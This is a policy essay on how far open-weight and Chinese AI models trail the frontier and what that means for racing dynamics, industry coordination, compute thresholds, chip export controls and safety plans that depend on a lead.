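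The lag also ignores price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same kind of comparison Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro only $0.28, about 45 times less. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere. Still, someone with a fixed budget can give a cheap model many more attempts. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 45 attempts is

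1 − 0.9^45 ≈ 99 percent

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a skill tends to fail in the same way each time. K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, and more cheap attempts may not change that.

The price advantage is fairly new. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability.

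The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open models were about seven months behind on this test in September 2026. That is longer than the lag on the general index, possibly because few developers are likely to train for this test specifically. Chinese companies may also have put less work into images.

### Is the lag shrinking?

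In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by about one year. That estimate is now out of date, but it is consistent with the 14 months that open developers took to match GPT-4. The table shows later results on the measures that organisations have reported.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, open models (Epoch AI) | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Steady or slightly longer |
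| General ability, Chinese models (Epoch AI, then 80,000 Hours) | 7 months on average, 2023 to 2025 | 6.5 months, late 2026 | Steady |
| Overall ability, Chinese models (CAISI) | 8 months, V4 Pro in April 2026 | 6 months, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | Shorter, but from only two models |
| Hacking, open models (AISI) | 6 to 10 months, models from January to September 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | Shrinking |
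| Hacking, open models (Epoch AI) | None | 6 to 7 months, October 2026 | Unknown |

The clearest change is in AISI's series, because AISI measured the same skills in both periods. AISI warned that the trend might not continue, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months may mean that the lag has grown again since June, or it may only reflect Epoch's different tests and counting rule.

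As with a lead, a lag that stays the same in months still means a growing gap in ability if the frontier speeds up.

Mozilla's report offers the most optimistic trend for open models. It uses measurements by METR, a research non-profit that rates models by how long a task they can complete half the time, in human working hours. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of 4.4 months, with open models doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so at those rates open models would catch up in

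0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

No other series suggests anything like this. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

However, the most recent news, which Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, is a forecast that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

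American politicians often interpret these numbers differently. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators keep describing China as catching up. Both descriptions can be true if Chinese developers copy each advance some months later and never overtake. The measurements fit the entry claim well, but none of them supports the persistence claim, which would need lags of years. Epoch found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

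### When a capability reaches a home computer

Most of these lags are for models that few people could run on their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so it would take almost 50 top gaming graphics cards, with 32 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. Mozilla described such models as open but out of reach for most people who download them.

Smaller models lag further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In Mozilla's comparison of open models by the hardware they need, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A model that fits on a single chip may still need a chip that few people own. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, fits on one Nvidia B300,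 but it needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, and the B300 is made for data centres.

The longer lag matters most for people who want to run a model at home, where no hosting company could notice what they use it for. Anyone willing to rent a server can use the larger models as soon as their developers publish the weights.

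## What more competitors do to coordination

A company several months behind the frontier can still affect what the leaders do, because a leader that slows down risks being overtaken. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how cautious a leader can be without losing its lead.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers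 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

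s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants the highest level of safety that the second team won't undercut, so it chooses its margin divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or complete safety if the margin is larger than the enmity. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the second team halves the margin, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although the leader is no more willing to risk disaster than before.

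Adding teams tends to shrink the margin between the best two. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average margin with n teams is µ ÷ (n + 1). That is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. When µ is low, skipping precautions helps a team more than being good at AI does.

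The table gives the chance of disaster, in percent, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when µ and e are both 0.5.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| 5 | 80 | 86 | 83 |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if µ is high, meaning that capability matters more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

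The model is unrealistic in several ways. Each team chooses its safety level only once, every pair of teams feels the same enmity, and teams gain capabilities independently, whereas real followers learn from the leader. The most important simplification for the few-projects assumption is that only the first AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless company that builds an equally dangerous system six months later could also do great harm.

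### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the more capable company gets further ahead of safety knowledge, which improves at a steady rate. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

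A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows why the risk has to be so high. Two players who always develop safely can each expect a payoff of 59. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe one can expect 121.6 if nothing goes wrong. Playing safe is the better reply to a safe opponent only if the unsafe player's chance of losing everything is at least

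1 − 59 ÷ 121.6 ≈ 51 percent

Falling behind drove unsafe development in the paper's experiment. Real companies care about more than their profits, which should make restraint somewhat easier than in either game.

The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe begins only when the companies are level. A company that is behind keeps racing, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite result, that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to a rival's move. For companies trying to keep an agreement over several years, Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably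 the better guide, and it supports letting independent evaluators into the laboratories.

### Two ways diffusion harms an agreement

An agreement needs more signatures as more companies become able to build dangerous systems. Suppose each company is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others. The chance that all of them sign is

0.9^3 ≈ 73 percent for three companies, and 0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent for ten

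In practice, companies' decisions are not independent. A company may sign an agreement because its rivals have signed, or refuse because one of them has refused. Still, each additional company is another that can refuse, and another to monitor once an agreement is in place.

A follower outside the agreement also limits how long the members can hold back. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. If the follower keeps its speed, it draws level after

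lag ÷ (1 − v)

where v is the members' speed as a fraction of the follower's. A follower six months behind draws level after six months if the members stop completely, and after a year if they continue at half speed. Adding more distant companies to the agreement does not change this, because the limit depends on the nearest follower that has not signed.

### Who signed and who did not

The table lists the main attempts to coordinate since 2023.

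| Attempt | Who took part | Notable absences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta in 2024 | Musk's company xAI and all Chinese developers |
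| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | More than 1,300 computer scientists | Companies, since the letter bound none of them |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Musk | The US government, which criticised the companies' request for legal protection |
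| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers |
| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | The two governments | All other governments |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Very few companies could have trained such a system then, so the conditions for an agreement were better than they have been since. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and in July Musk introduced xAI as a new competitor. Having few competitors is therefore not enough to bring about a pause if those competitors don't want to stop.

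The two agreements that followed required much less. Members of the Frontier Model Forum cooperate on safety research and share information, but they don't limit what they build. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. Anthropic later weakened its promise to pause.

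Zhipu's signature made the Seoul commitments the only one of these company agreements to include a leading Chinese developer from the start. But a follower can sign an agreement without changing what it releases. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article cites tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which the model refused none of the risky biology tasks.

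As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Those tools would matter most for followers that others have little reason to trust.

### From Amodei's proposal to the White House accord

Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge or agree on common aims, but competition law is an obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. The complaint relies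 on the companies' public statements, and the court has not yet decided whether these amount to an agreement.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging". An agreement among only a few parties is easier to reach but looks more like a cartel. If strong followers stay outside the agreement, customers can turn to them, which weakens the complaint about competition but also reduces the agreement's effect on safety.

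The White House accord avoids this problem by leaving out any limit on pace. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document in which companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They will aim to have minimum standards, and a first review by independent board members, by the end of January 2027.

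On 30 November the companies went further in public. Amodei called for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

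The same article quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who said that large companies could absorb the costs of Amodei's rules but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Sacks is right that embedded evaluators and waiting periods make little sense for thousands of small models. That is a reason not to rely on such rules for every danger, but it doesn't weaken the case for applying them to the companies that train the largest models.

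Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show that one company's delay doesn't stop the frontier from advancing, but they don't show that Google ignored Anthropic's example, because it may have finished the models long before.

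Amodei believes a company can influence its rivals by example, without a signed agreement. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. In the race model's terms, Anthropic may be raising the standard of safety while shrinking its rivals' margins.

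### The United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as established and said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

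When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips.

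Neither the incident channel nor the military pledge limits how fast anyone develops AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that for the channel, each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that a lag of months makes a larger agreement harder, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, this situation combines a small margin with high enmity. The talks might reduce the enmity, but export controls, which aim to increase the margin, may also increase the enmity.

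### Slowing the leaders also slows the copiers

The calculation of how soon an outsider catches up assumed that its speed does not depend on the members' speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Followers gain from distillation, from methods that the leaders have already proved, and from training material that becomes cheaper once a leader has used it. They get less of each when the frontier advances more slowly.

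ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American companies keep building but hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap may stay roughly the same. In the other, American companies give up some of their computing power. That costs them part of their lead, but less than one might expect, because each step in capability needs several times more compute than the last. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where k is about 0.17 and the frontier gains 0.55 a year, training with half the compute sets a company back by

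0.17 × log 2 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.21 years, or about two and a half months

This leaves out the experiments that the company could no longer run, so the true cost would be higher.

The argument makes an agreement among the few frontier companies look more useful than Amodei's limit suggests, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching a deal with China. The argument depends on the entry claim, which the evidence supports well. But it applies only once followers catch up to where the leaders stopped, because until then they can learn from existing models. Followers also have their own chips and researchers, so they would probably continue more slowly rather than stop.

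The two kinds of slowdown also affect safety differently. Holding models back from the public keeps followers from learning from them, but it does not slow development inside the leading companies. It also widens the gap between what those companies have and what outsiders can see, and Fudenberg and Koh found restraint hardest to sustain under that condition. Cutting compute slows development itself, but it uses up more of the lead.

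## What diffusion does to compute governance

Compute governance means steering AI through chips and data centres, for example by limiting who may buy chips or by placing duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. A government that controls chips can slow an AI company down without the company's agreement. Compute governance is probably the most practical way to act on the few-projects assumption, because governments can identify the important projects by what they must buy.

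### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the main case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They start from the fact that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, which makes access to them hard to restrict. For example, the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them easier to govern.

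Large amounts of compute are detectable. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30 percent of that in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 94 million chip-hours

A developer needs about 43,000 chips to finish in three months. That many chips fill a very large data centre with its own power supply and cooling, which is hard to hide.

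Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of those used in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

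Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules, all without affecting ordinary computers. In 2022, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were AI chips for data centres.

Sastry and colleagues rated trained models as harder than compute to detect, withhold and measure, although their supply is just as concentrated. One copy of a model needs little compute to run, so officials can't easily find it. They also expected cheaper training to weaken compute governance slowly. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls every year, but the compute needed to build the best model of the day keeps rising. Governments can therefore use chips to regulate developers at the frontier, as the entry claim implies, but can't easily use them to regulate developers who catch up later.

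### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from hackers. Developers of general-purpose models below that threshold have lighter duties, such as documentation and respect for copyright. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the lower limit for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP.

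These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these requests do not imply that any company broke the law. It adds that an open licence does not exempt a developer whose model poses a systemic risk, and that developers have extra time to comply for models on the market before August 2025. The Act can therefore apply to a developer like Zhipu if it offers its models in Europe. The Commission could fine the company, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

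President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use the 10^26 threshold.

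### How a fixed threshold wears away

A fixed threshold covers less and less capability as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10^26 FLOP two years later with

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could then train a model that barely crosses the European threshold but matches one that just crossed the American threshold. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, this would be possible after one year instead of two.

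Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much compute as the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the threshold but scored higher in DeepSeek's own tests. A rule based only on compute would put heavier duties on the model that scored lower.

Distillation lowers the count further. A company can train a large teacher and then a smaller student that is nearly as capable but stays under 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The firm doubts that companies could always evade the rules this way, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. The AI Act's preamble suggests also counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. That is reasonable when one company owns both models, but much harder to apply when a follower trains on a competitor's answers, because the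 competitor's computers did the work and the follower may deny having used the answers.

Reasoning at run time adds capability without adding to training compute. A model can write out longer reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth five to twenty times more training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with up to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

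Published weights let other people make such improvements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that for pre-training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses from those duties, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model for $200 will also fall far below it.

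### Hooker's critique and the reply

Because of these problems, Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that nobody had justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*).

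Hooker's main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. The best score among models with up to 13 billion weights on a public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 percent. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many weights. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the usual rule of thumb Llama took about a fifth of the compute. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

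She also showed how developers could manipulate the count. Biden's lower limit for biology applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. At least one biological model had already used six times as much compute as the limit without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker recommended a threshold adjusted each year to that year's models, and an index that combines compute with measures of what a model can do.

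Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually means better prediction of text, better prediction usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer attention, and test results would determine which safeguards its developer needs. European law already uses similar filters, such as the rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society.

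In their view, the better measures come too late. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can't know how many users it has until after release. By contrast, a developer has to estimate training compute in advance to plan the run, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or methods. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) similarly attributes the popularity of thresholds to the fact that they identify potentially dangerous models early and easily.

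Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute ends up with a weaker model. This is true if the developer's methods stay the same, but the main exception is distillation, which lets a follower replace some of its own compute with a stronger model's answers. Thresholds work well as a first filter for companies that train from scratch at the frontier, but they are least reliable for fast followers, which officials would need capability tests to find.

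### How many models will cross

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
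|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Not all of these models would fall under European or American law, since some developers will offer theirs only elsewhere. But the count could also be too low, because the data include only notable models and the forecast leaves out modified versions. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 165 models came under the Act, there would be more than four for each of them.

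France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April 2026 it had still not promised to do so, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

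A higher threshold would reduce the work, but it would also leave out more models that get the same capability from less compute. Diffusion creates both problems at once, so no single threshold can solve them. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move the threshold in each direction and do not claim that the reasons on one side always outweigh those on the other.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small office could manage. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a model that set the record would drop out of range after

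log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

If the compute threshold rises over time, newly trained models of the same size would escape scrutiny, even though more developers could afford to build them. A moving threshold tracks the entry claim but does not rely on the control claim. It makes sense only if other rules cover older capabilities that remain dangerous.

### Export controls

American limits on chip sales to China are the largest test of compute governance so far. They began in October 2022 and have changed repeatedly.

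| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks sales to China of the fastest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Adds Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3 |
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule sets limits on chip exports to most countries |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules |
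| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the diffusion rule before companies have to comply |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government |
| November 2026 | Limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

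When DeepSeek's models alarmed investors in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier without the best chips, and some argued that scarcity had forced it to become more efficient. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia was losing sales because of the controls, but Sastry and colleagues had also warned a year earlier that denying China chips would give it a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain, which could eventually end the concentration that makes compute governance possible.

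Amodei argued the opposite in an essay that January. He thought V3's cost was roughly what the usual fall in training costs would predict. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had collected about 50,000 advanced chips, many before the rules tightened, and concluded that the controls had not yet had their full effect. He expected them to matter more once the best systems needed millions of chips. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and benefits if the controls work.

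V3 was a poor test of either side's argument because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year. The model is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but weak evidence of what happens when a company cannot get strong chips at all. It also suggests that controls on the scale of tens of thousands of chips cannot prevent a training run that needs about 2,000 for two months. A shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

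The evidence since then suggests that the controls hurt Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek's R2 was late after training on Huawei chips failed. Moonshot and Alibaba came to depend on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which they would have had little reason to rent if they could easily have bought the same chips at home. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in The Straits Times described distillation as a way to reuse one expensive query many times when computing power is short. However, Chinese models stayed roughly half a year behind while the controls were in force. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them, and American companies were buying far more chips over the same period.

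The H20 shows how run-time reasoning complicates such rules. The 2023 controls focused on how fast a chip does arithmetic, which matters most in training. By that measure the H20 is six to seven times slower than the H200. But it reads its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The controls, written mainly to slow training, had allowed a chip well suited to generating long chains of reasoning.

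The diffusion rule would have covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as chips. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The exemption was sensible, since restricting a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But it meant that one strong open release anywhere would have lifted the restriction on every weaker closed model.

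Control over closed models can still be very strong. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department could not have forced a similar shutdown of GLM-5.2, whose weights Zhipu published four days later.

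The limits of November 2026 apply the same idea to rented chips. Earlier rules mainly concerned where chips were, so a Chinese company could use them in another country without importing them. Renting is also easier to stop than smuggling, because a data centre can cut off a customer immediately but a government cannot easily recover a smuggled chip. The reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot are the first sign that the limits work. If Moonshot loses its foreign compute and still releases Kimi K4 on its old schedule, that would be strong evidence that these controls matter less than Washington thinks.

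### Training, serving and running one copy

The effect of compute controls depends heavily on how much compute an activity needs. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, so controls can slow it down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global register of chips and building some limits into the hardware, such as fixed caps on how chips connect to each other. Chips that companies have already bought would lack these limits. Built-in controls would also give governments, or hackers who broke into the system, great power over an important industry.

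Serving a model to millions of people also takes many chips. Run-time reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer, so its growth makes chip controls more useful for limiting large-scale use, even as it weakens training thresholds. A country short of chips can have a strong model and still be unable to offer it widely. A criminal group short of chips would likewise be unable to run thousands of copies of a hacking agent at once.

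One copy is a different matter. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1, so at least 12 chips

In practice someone would probably rent two standard eight-chip servers, which would cost $48 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. A run on 16 chips falls far below a limit meant for runs of 43,000, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of universities and ordinary businesses.

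A cloud company could still check what its customers run, but not what people run on their own machines. Chip controls may delay when a developer can train and publish a dangerous model, but once the model is published, they can limit only how many copies people run.

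## Safety plans that depend on a lead

Chip controls can delay a rival, but the delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the time well. Many safety plans rely on this. A careful project gets ahead, slows down to make its systems safe, and finishes before less careful competitors catch up. Such a plan can work only if

time the safety work takes < length of the lead

Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, since much of it is research on unsolved problems. The length of the lead is easier to estimate, because companies release models on known dates and outsiders score their performance.

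### How long a lead each plan needs

OpenAI's 2018 Charter included a plan for what OpenAI would do if it did not have the lead. Because it worried that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for safety, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The leading project would then have one fewer competitor and could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

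OpenAI's promise to join a leading project that shares its values works best when there are only two projects. If there are five and OpenAI joins the leader, the leader still has three competitors. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and it has never publicly said that anyone met the condition. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

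In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that no longer included the company's promise to stop competing and help a leading project (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation suits a crowded field better than a promise to help one leader, but the principles don't specify what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

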